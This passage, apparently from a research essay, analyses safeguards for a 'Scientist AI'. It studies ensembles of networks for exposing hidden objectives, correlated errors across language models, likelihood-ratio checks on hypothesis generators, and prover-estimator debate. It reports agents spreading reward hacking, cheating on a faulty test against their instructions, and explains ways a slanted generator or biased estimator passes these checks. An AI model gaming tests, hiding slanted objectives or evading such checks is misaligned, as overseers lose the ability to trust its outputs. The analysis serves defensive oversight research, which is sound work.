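Researchers could test this directly by training five estimators and teaching one of them to lower its rain forecasts by 0.01 whenever a query doesn't mention a rain gauge. If each network's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest and lowest of five unaltered forecasts will typically differ by about 0.047, so no single query would reveal the altered network. After about 45 queries without a gauge, its average difference from the other four would be three times the expected noise, which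 is enough to stand out. This assumes that ordinary errors are independent across queries and that someone thinks to group the queries by whether they mention a gauge.

### False alarms, withheld answers and cost

Most disagreements will have innocent causes. On average, two of the 100 BERT copies gave different labels to 6.9% of ordinary examples. Suppose the members of an ensemble disagree that often for innocent reasons, and one member slants its answer on one query in 1,000 because of a hidden goal. Out of 10,000 queries, about 690 would raise a false alarm and 10 a real one, so investigators would have to examine around 70 disagreements to find one caused by the hidden goal.

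Requiring agreement makes the remaining answers more reliable but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Of 9,815 test examples, all 100 copies were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. Requiring unanimity would have withheld at least 28% of the answers, and at least 92.5% of the rest would have been correct, compared with about 84% for a single copy.

Training and running five networks costs about five times as much as one, and Demski's version with 100 would cost 100 times as much. Developers could save money by starting every copy from the same pretrained weights, as McCoy and his co-authors did, but the copies would then share any goal that had formed during pretraining. It may be better to save on running costs by consulting the whole ensemble only on queries where an error could do serious harm. The scaffold would have to select those queries, so that a deviant network could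 not avoid the comparison.

An ensemble may be least useful for new discoveries. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that training can miss a good theory entirely. If only one of five networks finds such a theory, a rule that favours consensus will suppress its answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a network that stands out as better than the rest could also be malicious. They cite a random-number generator that looked like the best-designed option when a US agency made it a standard, but later turned out to contain a National Security Agency backdoor.

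Researchers could sometimes tell the two apart by including the written-out theory in the query to all five networks, because recognizing a good theory is usually easier than finding one. If the other four then move towards the dissenter's answer, that answer probably reflected a good theory they had missed. If they don't, the dissenter needs a closer look.

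## Why independently trained networks make the same errors

If five networks fail independently and each has a 0.1 chance of having a harmful objective, the chance that all five have one is 1 in 100,000. Software engineers relied on the same assumption of independence decades earlier. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs that turned the signals red if the two programs disagreed.

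### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through several million.

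Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. Given their individual failure rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common ones occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single application, and that a larger number of versions might still be reliable enough.

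### When some queries are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why people who work independently can still fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of possible programmers whose program would fail on x. This is now usually called the difficulty of x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with a probability equal to the average of θ. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

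P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, so joint failure is at least as likely as independence predicts. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

The model also applies to neural networks, with training runs in place of programmers. Suppose each of five networks fails on 10% of queries. In the second row of the table below, one query in ten is hard, and each network fails on 55% of the hard queries and 5% of the rest. In the third row, all five networks fail on the same 5% of queries because of something they have in common, and their other failures are independent.

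| | Two particular networks fail | At least three fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01 | 0.0086 | 0.00001 |
| Some queries harder than others | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.0050 |
| A shared cause | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

With the shared cause, all five networks fail together about 5,000 times as often as independence predicts. Voting also raises the error rate on the hard queries in the second row, from 55% for a single network to 59% for a majority of five, and adding more networks would raise it further.

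For hidden objectives, θ(x) is the proportion of training runs that would produce a network that slants its answer to x. If one run in a thousand produces a given objective, θ is 0.001 on the queries it affects, and an ensemble will almost certainly expose it. If nearly every run produces it, θ is close to 1 on those queries, and an ensemble gives no protection. The average of θ over all queries could be tiny in both cases, because the objective might affect only a few of them.

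Developers also cannot easily confirm independence by testing. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% sure that five networks fail together less than once in 100,000 queries, a developer would need about 300,000 queries with known answers and no joint failure among them.

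### How often language models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In a dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60% compared with 33%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since most questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others. But neither θ nor a vote distinguishes between errors caused by a tempting answer and errors caused by a flaw in the models.

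When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall. In the dataset with 71 models, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 13.5 points higher. In the larger dataset, a shared company (6.6 points) and a shared architecture (7.6) mattered more than accuracy (5.0). Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who uses a second model to check the first may therefore not know how independent the two are.

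Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is

(0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.46,

where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this.

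A panel of models therefore contains fewer opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

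Adding similar models could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible.

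Even the average correlation doesn't determine how often all members fail together. Suppose three networks are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong on an eighth of queries. But if the number of wrong networks is always even, they are never all wrong together, and if it is always odd, they are all wrong on a quarter of queries.

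Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool from 21 providers failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the answer key could account for some of these failures, since the pool included models that can solve much harder problems. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer choices, every model failed on the same 12.7%.

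Forecasting is closer to what an estimator does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions with known outcomes. Some of that correlation could come from the outcomes themselves, because each error is the difference between a forecast and an outcome that is the same for all three models. Two perfect forecasters would both say 50% for every toss of a fair coin, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. A fairer test for an inference network would compare its answers with exact posteriors, which researchers can calculate for small problems such as the wet lawn.

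Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where both models reject the true claim and accept its opposite. An estimator trained to give coherent probabilities would rarely contradict itself, so the check would miss most of its shared errors.

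### Do networks learn the same picture of the world?

Shared errors might come from shared internal representations. A network converts each input into a long list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Researchers can compare two networks by finding, say, the ten nearest neighbours of each input in both. The average fraction of neighbours the networks share gives a similarity score from 0 to 1.

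In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this measure on 78 vision models and found that the ones that performed well on many tasks were more alike. Language models also became more similar to vision models as they improved, despite learning from text rather than pictures. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions, which rules out many complicated alternatives.

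The highest reported similarity between language and vision networks was only 0.16, but this is still well above chance in a large test. When each item's ten nearest neighbours are drawn from 1,000 other items, unrelated networks would score 0.01.

Other measures of similarity proved less reliable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated, because wider layers increase chance similarity and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, recalculating the score and counting only the excess over the shuffled result. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

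*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) partly restored the broader claim. It linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also grew with the models' capacity after the same correction. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. So networks seem to agree increasingly on which items are related, but much less on exactly how closely.

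This convergence makes it less likely that a network with a different architecture would fail to detect the details that a hidden rule depends on, but it doesn't show that networks acquire the same goals. Two networks could represent rain gauges in nearly the same way, while only one uses that representation to determine when to slant a forecast.

### Which hidden objectives would be shared

Independently trained networks are likely to learn the same objective if the data or the training method favours it. Imitating human conclusions is one example, because popular mistakes appear throughout the training text. All five members of an ensemble could learn to repeat these mistakes, and their agreement would make the wrong answers look reliable. Stories about deceptive AI systems are another source of shared objectives, because every developer's training data contains them.

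A rule that slants forecasts only when nobody owns a rain gauge has no such support, so it would probably arise by accident in one run. Some objectives fall between these extremes because many runs learn them and many don't, like the word-matching shortcut in some of the 100 BERT copies. If an objective forms in 40% of runs, all five networks will have it 1% of the time and at least three will have it 32% of the time.

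The preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe could affect both kinds. If it grows stronger with scale, complicated accidental objectives should become rarer, which is good for any single network. The remaining objectives would be the simple ones that many runs find, which are the hardest for an ensemble to expose.

Experiments on subliminal learning show how much can depend on the starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time to more than 60%, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way from a teacher trained to write insecure code.

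The traits mostly failed to spread when teacher and student came from different base models. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In a test with small image networks, a student learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher's meaningless extra outputs on random noise, but only if both networks started with the same weights.

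This is good evidence that each member of an ensemble should have its own starting weights from the beginning of pretraining. Copies of one pretrained network could pass traits to each other through training data that looks harmless. The Scientist AI's estimator learns partly from synthetic data that its world model generates, so developers should also start those two from different weights. Different starting weights don't protect against a trait that is plain in the text, because any capable network can learn a popular mistake by reading it.

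### When members see one another's work

Independence can also disappear after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by using a cheat that their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

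If five such agents work separately, the chance that all five cheat is 0.07⁵, or about 0.000002. If one agent goes first and the other four see its accepted work, the chance rises to roughly 0.07 × 0.94⁴, or 0.055, even though the weights are the same.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. It was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share to 12%.

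Resetting the agents reduced the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Stateless estimators would have the same advantage, as long as the scaffold did not paste one network's answer into another's query.

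These agents wrote code to pass tests, and an estimator has no test to pass, so the percentages may not apply to it. The experiments still complicate one way of investigating a lone dissenter, which is to show its theory to the other four networks and see whether they move towards it. They might move because the theory is good or because another network proposed it. The scaffold should record all five answers before it shares any of them. It could then present the theory without naming its source, alongside a rival theory of similar length.

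Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the members of an ensemble that included it would have disagreed every time. This may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Ways to make networks differ

The obvious way to add variety is to use models from different developers. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors and the number of independent votes five such models would provide, calculated with Kohli's formula. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity.

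| Test | Same family | Votes out of five | Different families | Votes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 1.6 | 0.459 | 1.8 |
| Chen, hard questions | 0.402 | 1.9 | 0.380 | 2.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 2.1 |

Mixing families helps in every row, but at best it adds about half a vote. It can also cost accuracy. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

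p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 0.2 and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family lowers ρ to 0.26 and the joint error to 8.2%. If the replacement is wrong 25% of the time, the joint error is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. In the actual tests, mixing families reduced shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% with one probe and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Chen found that a mixed ensemble beats repeated answers from a single model when the members are equally good.

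The evidence is mixed on whether using different architectures makes errors less alike. Kim and colleagues found that models that share an architecture make more similar errors, but preliminary results from Goel and colleagues suggest that switching from transformers to Mamba, a design that processes text in sequence, may not be enough to make models differ. The opaque serial depth of a new architecture might also be harder to limit.

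Separate training data should help most against objectives that come from the data. The only direct measurement is small-scale. Gorbett and colleagues trained two probes on separate halves of their data instead of the same examples. For one kind of probe, the correlation fell by 0.043, but the error rate of the better probe in each pair rose from 18.6% to 21.0%, and shared false acceptances did not change. The other kind showed no benefit.

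A less demanding arrangement would divide the data into five parts by source and leave a different part out of each network's training. Each network would still see 80% of the data. If an objective came from a single source, such as fiction about AI, one network would lack it, and a difference between its output and the others' could reveal the objective. The scaffold would have to treat a single differing output as a warning, because a majority vote would discard it. Objectives supported by several sources would remain in all five networks.

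Varying the training objective has limited promise for the Scientist AI, because any suitable loss must reach zero only at the exact posterior, so every such loss trains the network toward the same answers. Different losses could still produce different errors before the network reaches the posterior, and a hidden goal would have to be in those errors. Huh and colleagues cite research in which vision models trained on labelled pictures closely matched others trained without labels, which is a reason to expect only modest differences. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing the objective reduces shared hidden goals.

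Knight and Leveson doubted that chance alone would provide enough diversity. They pointed out that hardware engineers study how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it. Developers of inference networks don't yet have a comparable method. According to Goel and colleagues, making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is an open problem.

Testing can reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If developers retrain all five networks until they pass the same safety tests, the remaining faults will be ones those tests miss, and they may be the same in every network. Knight and Leveson avoided this by giving each program its own set of 200 acceptance tests. Developers could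 similarly reserve some tests for a single network each, but every network would then miss some tests that might have caught its faults.

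## Checking the hypothesis generator against a likelihood estimator

The check compares how often the generator proposes each hypothesis with the estimator's calculation of how well that hypothesis explains the data. Bayes' rule determines how these two quantities must be related, so an auditor can test the generator without knowing the right answer to the query. Comparing the answers of several networks cannot expose an error they all share.

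### One number for every hypothesis

Write h for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

P(h given D) = P(h) × P(D given h) / P(D).

Swapping the two posterior terms gives

P(h) × P(D given h) / P(h given D) = P(D).

The right-hand side is the overall probability of the data, and it doesn't depend on h. Now replace the posterior on the left with q(h), the probability that the generator proposes h. If the generator is correct, the ratio

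P(h) × P(D given h) / q(h)

is the same for every hypothesis. The reverse is also true. If the ratio is the same for every possible hypothesis, q(h) is proportional to prior times likelihood, and since the generator's probabilities add up to 1, they must be the posterior.

When the lawn is wet, prior times likelihood is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for rain and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for no rain. If it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run.

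| Generator's probability of rain | Ratio for rain | Ratio for no rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4545 (correct) | 0.2 / 0.4545 = 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.5455 = 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 / 0.30 = 0.667 | 0.24 / 0.70 = 0.343 |

The unequal ratios show that the generator that puts rain at 0.30 is wrong, without anyone having to calculate 0.4545 first. They also show the direction of its error, because the ratio is too high for any hypothesis it proposes too rarely.

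The check also works on a single query. A generator might propose rain too rarely only when the homeowner has no rain gauge. It could look accurate on average, but its ratios would be unequal on those queries.

### Two ways to pass with the wrong answer

Suppose the generator never proposes rain. It proposes "no rain" with probability 1, so the only ratio is 0.24 / 1 = 0.24. The generator passes because there is no second ratio to compare with the first. In general, the constant equals the part of P(D) that comes from the hypotheses the generator proposes, here 0.24 out of 0.44. Someone who knew that 44% of mornings are wet would notice the shortfall, but nobody knows the overall probability of a real scientific dataset.

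A generator that proposes rain once in 1,000 tries is almost as hard to catch, because a batch of 100 proposals has only about a 10% chance of including rain. If rain does appear, the mismatch is obvious, since its ratio is 200, against 0.24 for no rain.

The remedy is to test hypotheses from sources other than the generator being checked. Ten draws from the prior would include rain at least once 89% of the time. Nearly all draws from a prior over scientific theories would fit the data badly, so other generators and the published literature are better sources in that case. They can reveal a missing hypothesis only if at least one of them includes it.

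The other way a wrong answer can pass the check is if the estimator has the same bias as the generator. Suppose the generator gives rain a probability of 0.30, and the estimator reports 0.103 for rain's prior times likelihood when the correct value is 0.20. The ratio for rain is then 0.103 / 0.30 = 0.343, the same as for no rain. Every hypothesis is on the list and the ratios agree, but the answer is wrong by 15 percentage points.

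This bias does distort the estimator's other probabilities. If the prior probability of rain is still 0.2, the estimator must put the probability that rain wets the grass at only 51%. It must also put the share of wet mornings at 34.3% instead of 44%, and imply that 9.7% of mornings have rain and dry grass, which never happens on this lawn. Bengio and colleagues rely on this effect in their 2026 paper when they argue that the constraints that make the estimator accurate also penalize coordinated deception. The argument is good where records exist, since a diary of rainy mornings would immediately contradict the estimator, but a false estimate about something nobody has measured is penalized much less.

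### Training a generator with the same identity

Generative flow networks, which sample explanations in proportion to a score, can learn directly from this identity. Such a network builds an explanation in steps, for example by choosing first whether it rained and then whether the sprinkler ran. The loss introduced by *Trajectory balance* (2022) is

[log(Z × forward probabilities) − log(score × backward probabilities)]².

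The forward probabilities are the probabilities of the steps the network took, multiplied together. Z is a single learned number, the same for all explanations. If the network could have reached the same explanation by several routes, the backward probabilities divide the score among them. If the order of steps is fixed, there is only one route, and the backward probabilities equal 1.

A correct network assigns the explanation "rain and sprinkler" a probability of 0.4545 × 0.3. Multiplied by Z = 0.44, this equals the explanation's score of 0.06, so the loss is zero. If the network assigns rain a probability of 0.30 but gets the second step right, the best Z is 0.419 and the average loss on the network's own samples is 0.093. If the network never proposes rain, Z settles at 0.24 and the loss on its own samples is zero.

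Older losses for these networks compared neighbouring steps, so a correction at the end of a long explanation took many updates to reach the first steps. Trajectory balance scores the whole sequence of steps at once. In the experiments it trained networks faster and better, although long sequences can make individual updates noisier. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) cites a proof that, with the backward probabilities fixed, the loss has a single global minimum, where the network samples from the target distribution. That minimum covers every explanation, including those the network would not propose by itself, so developers can train on explanations from other sources. A single rainy example gives the network that never proposes rain an infinite loss.

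The backward probabilities also correct for a text generator's ability to express one hypothesis in many ways, such as "it rained" and "rain fell overnight". If the generator divides rain's 0.4545 evenly among ten wordings, each has a probability of 0.04545, and the simple ratio comes to 4.4 instead of 0.44, so a correct generator would fail the check. Multiplying the score by a backward probability of 0.1 for each wording restores 0.44. This correction requires knowing which wordings are equivalent. Bengio and colleagues observe that differently written causal models can mean the same thing and that their system would have to learn to recognize this.

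Self-consistency losses apply the identity to networks that estimate posteriors in other ways. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for variance in the logarithm of the ratio across hypotheses. For the generator that puts rain at 0.30, that variance is the same 0.093. The method can use a known likelihood or one that a second network learns. With a learned likelihood, the penalty is zero for both the truth and the combination of 0.30 and 0.103, so the ordinary training loss on simulated data has to distinguish them.

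### Testing a trained generator

The ratio in the check is also the importance weight that corrects a network's proposals when a system refines its answer. The spread of the weights gives an effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which estimates how many samples from the exact posterior the weighted proposals are worth. A thousand proposals from the generator that puts rain at 0.30 are worth about 898, an efficiency of 90%. This sounds healthy for a generator whose main answer is off by 15 points. Effective sample size measures how useful the proposals are after correction, and a slanted generator can score well on it. An auditor looking for a hidden goal should look at which hypotheses have high weights as well as at the total. The generator that never proposes rain has an efficiency of 100%.

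Simulation-based calibration does catch that generator. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) described the method in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. A program draws a hypothesis from the prior and simulates data from it. The network receives only the data and produces, say, 99 samples of possible hypotheses. If the network is calibrated, the true value of a quantity such as the amount of rain is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted samples. If it falls at the ends too often, the network is overconfident.

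With only two hypotheses, this check amounts to counting. In the earlier simulation of 1,000 mornings, it rained on 200 of the 440 wet ones. A generator that gives rain a probability of 0.30 would propose it for 132 of the wet mornings, and one that omits rain would propose it for none. Both counts are clearly too low. The second generator's omission is detectable because the hypotheses come from the simulator.

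Calibration checks can also miss errors. A generator that ignores the grass and proposes rain on 20% of all mornings passes if the auditor pools wet and dry mornings, since it did rain on 20% of them. Because the results are averages over many simulated datasets, the auditor would miss a bias that appears in one situation in 1,000 unless they tested that situation separately. The method also depends on an accurate simulator. If the simulator wrongly makes rain wet the grass only 51% of the time, it produces about 343 wet mornings, with rain on 103 (30%) of them, so the generator that puts the probability of rain at 0.30 passes.

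### Merging black holes

Astronomers have used the check on a large scale. The LIGO and Virgo detectors record gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from mergers of distant black holes. A hypothesis about a merger is a list of numbers, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the position in the sky. For any such list, physicists can calculate the signal that general relativity predicts and subtract it from the recording. The likelihood is the probability of the remaining noise, which they can calculate without a neural network.

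*Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021) describes an early version that estimated only the position in the sky. A network produced an approximate map for each simulated merger, and importance weights turned it into the exact posterior. Some of the maps were too crude for this to be efficient.

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the full list of numbers for 42 real mergers, using two different models of the signal. The median efficiency was about 10%, so 100,000 proposals were equivalent to about 10,000 exact samples. The method was about a hundred times as efficient as standard sampling methods. The average weight estimates P(D), which astronomers use to compare models of the signal. The uncertainty in the logarithm of P(D) was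 about a tenth of what standard methods gave. The researchers could also tell from a low efficiency when the network had failed on a particular merger.

The corrected results soon became a standard for judging other networks. Detector noise changes over time, and a network trained on old noise can become inaccurate. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) appeared a month after the method's first preprint and compared three networks on mergers from the detectors' third observing run. One was trained on noise from the start of the run, another on noise from the whole run and the third on synthetic noise. The paper used the importance-sampled posterior as the reference for all three. In 2025 Dax, Green and colleagues extended their approach to merging neutron stars, with a network that completes an analysis in about a second. *BilbyFlow* (2026)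 offers astronomers a user-friendly tool for this kind of network.

This is strong evidence that the check can make a fast, fallible network reliable enough for serious science. It also shows that the check depends heavily on the likelihood. The network's errors could be corrected, unless it missed whole regions, because the likelihood supplied the physics. If the model of the signal were wrong, the weights would reproduce its error, which is one reason to run two models. The Scientist AI would mostly deal with statements in ordinary language, for which there is no equation like the one for a gravitational wave.

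### Consistency between forecasts

Researchers can also test an estimator without a generator, by asking it logically related questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). In their example, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. Someone could sell the model a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The guaranteed profit of 20 cents measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

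Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. That makes consistency useful for questions whose answers will take years to arrive, which include many of the questions people would put to a guardrail about harm. On the lawn, the matching test is whether

P(rain given wet) × P(wet) = P(wet given rain) × P(rain).

The correct answers give 0.4545 × 0.44 ≈ 0.2 on the left and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 on the right. An estimator that answers these four questions separately could easily give answers that make the two sides unequal.

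The estimator that shares the generator's bias still passes, because 0.30 × 0.343 and 0.514 × 0.2 are both 0.103. No trader could make a guaranteed profit from its forecasts, but someone who had watched the lawn for a month could make a very good profit on average. That requires evidence from outside the network.

### Why the generator might not need to be neutral

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues claimed that only the estimator has to be neutral. They compare the design to a proof system, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. For example, a prover can show that 8,051 is not prime by writing 83 × 97. The verifier can check this by multiplying the two numbers, so the prover's motives don't matter. They also cite results from 1998 on proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen places. A prover can write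 any ordinary proof in this form, and a verifier who repeats the test will almost certainly catch a false one.

Probabilities have no certificate as simple as 83 × 97, but the law of total probability does similar work. After one wet morning, the sprinkler works with probability 0.6875, and the probability of rain is 0.4545 if it works and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose a self-serving generator wants to exaggerate the chance of rain and therefore raises only the possibility that the sprinkler is broken. In the 2026 design, the generator chooses the statement but the estimator decides how probable it is. The estimator gives "broken" a probability of 0.3125 and its opposite 0.6875, and the answer is

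0.3125 × 1 + 0.6875 × 0.4545 = 0.625,

exactly as before. With a perfect estimator, no choice of statements can move the answer. This seems the best argument for the claim, and it is a real improvement on letting a network reason its way to a conclusion and then believing it.

A real estimator makes errors, and the generator can choose among them. Suppose the answer varies randomly by about 0.02 depending on which statements the estimator considers first. If the generator could try 1,000 sets of statements and submit the one with the highest result, the answer would rise by about 0.065, from 0.625 to 0.69. The selection alone would cause this slant, since every probability would still come from the neutral estimator. This could happen even if the generator had no goal, because training that rewarded it for changing the estimator's answer would have the same effect. The scaffold should therefore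 average over sets of statements that it samples itself, and treat a large spread in the results as a reason to withhold the answer.

The other weakness is that the check can miss omissions. A prover who supplies no factors has not shown that a number is prime, and an estimator that approves every explanation it sees has not shown that the generator included the important ones. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process is safe, and the generator leaves out the reaction that causes explosions. A perfect estimator would still give the right probability, but a real one may need the explanation to detect the danger. So the claim that "only the estimator must be neutral" is too strong for a network with limited computation, which also needs the generator to be thorough, though not necessarily honest.

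Fornasiere and colleagues also expect the generator to make hidden preferences in the estimator easier to find, since predictions would have to pass through causal statements that people can read. This reasoning applies only when the system uses those statements. In the formal design that followed in July, the estimator may also answer without the generator.

### What prover-estimator debate assumes

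Fornasiere and colleagues cite *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which is closer to their design than classical proof systems are. The paper considers an estimator that cannot answer every question it faces in AI debate, where two AI systems argue over a question that is too hard for a person, and a person's judgment of some small part of the argument determines the rewards.

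A known weakness of ordinary debate is that an honest debater can know an argument is flawed without being able to locate the flaw. Suppose one debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, and that may be beyond both debaters.

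The new protocol gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn. This continues for d rounds, until a person can judge what is left.

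The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of an error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the smallest factor. The prover knows no more than the estimator about where that factor is, so it cannot expect to gain by challenging any of these probabilities. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, only to be reasonably uncertain about where it is.

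The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for all provers. An honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, even against an estimator with unlimited computation. This requires that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. The second part states that for every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to

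(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could. This part holds whether or not the argument is stable.

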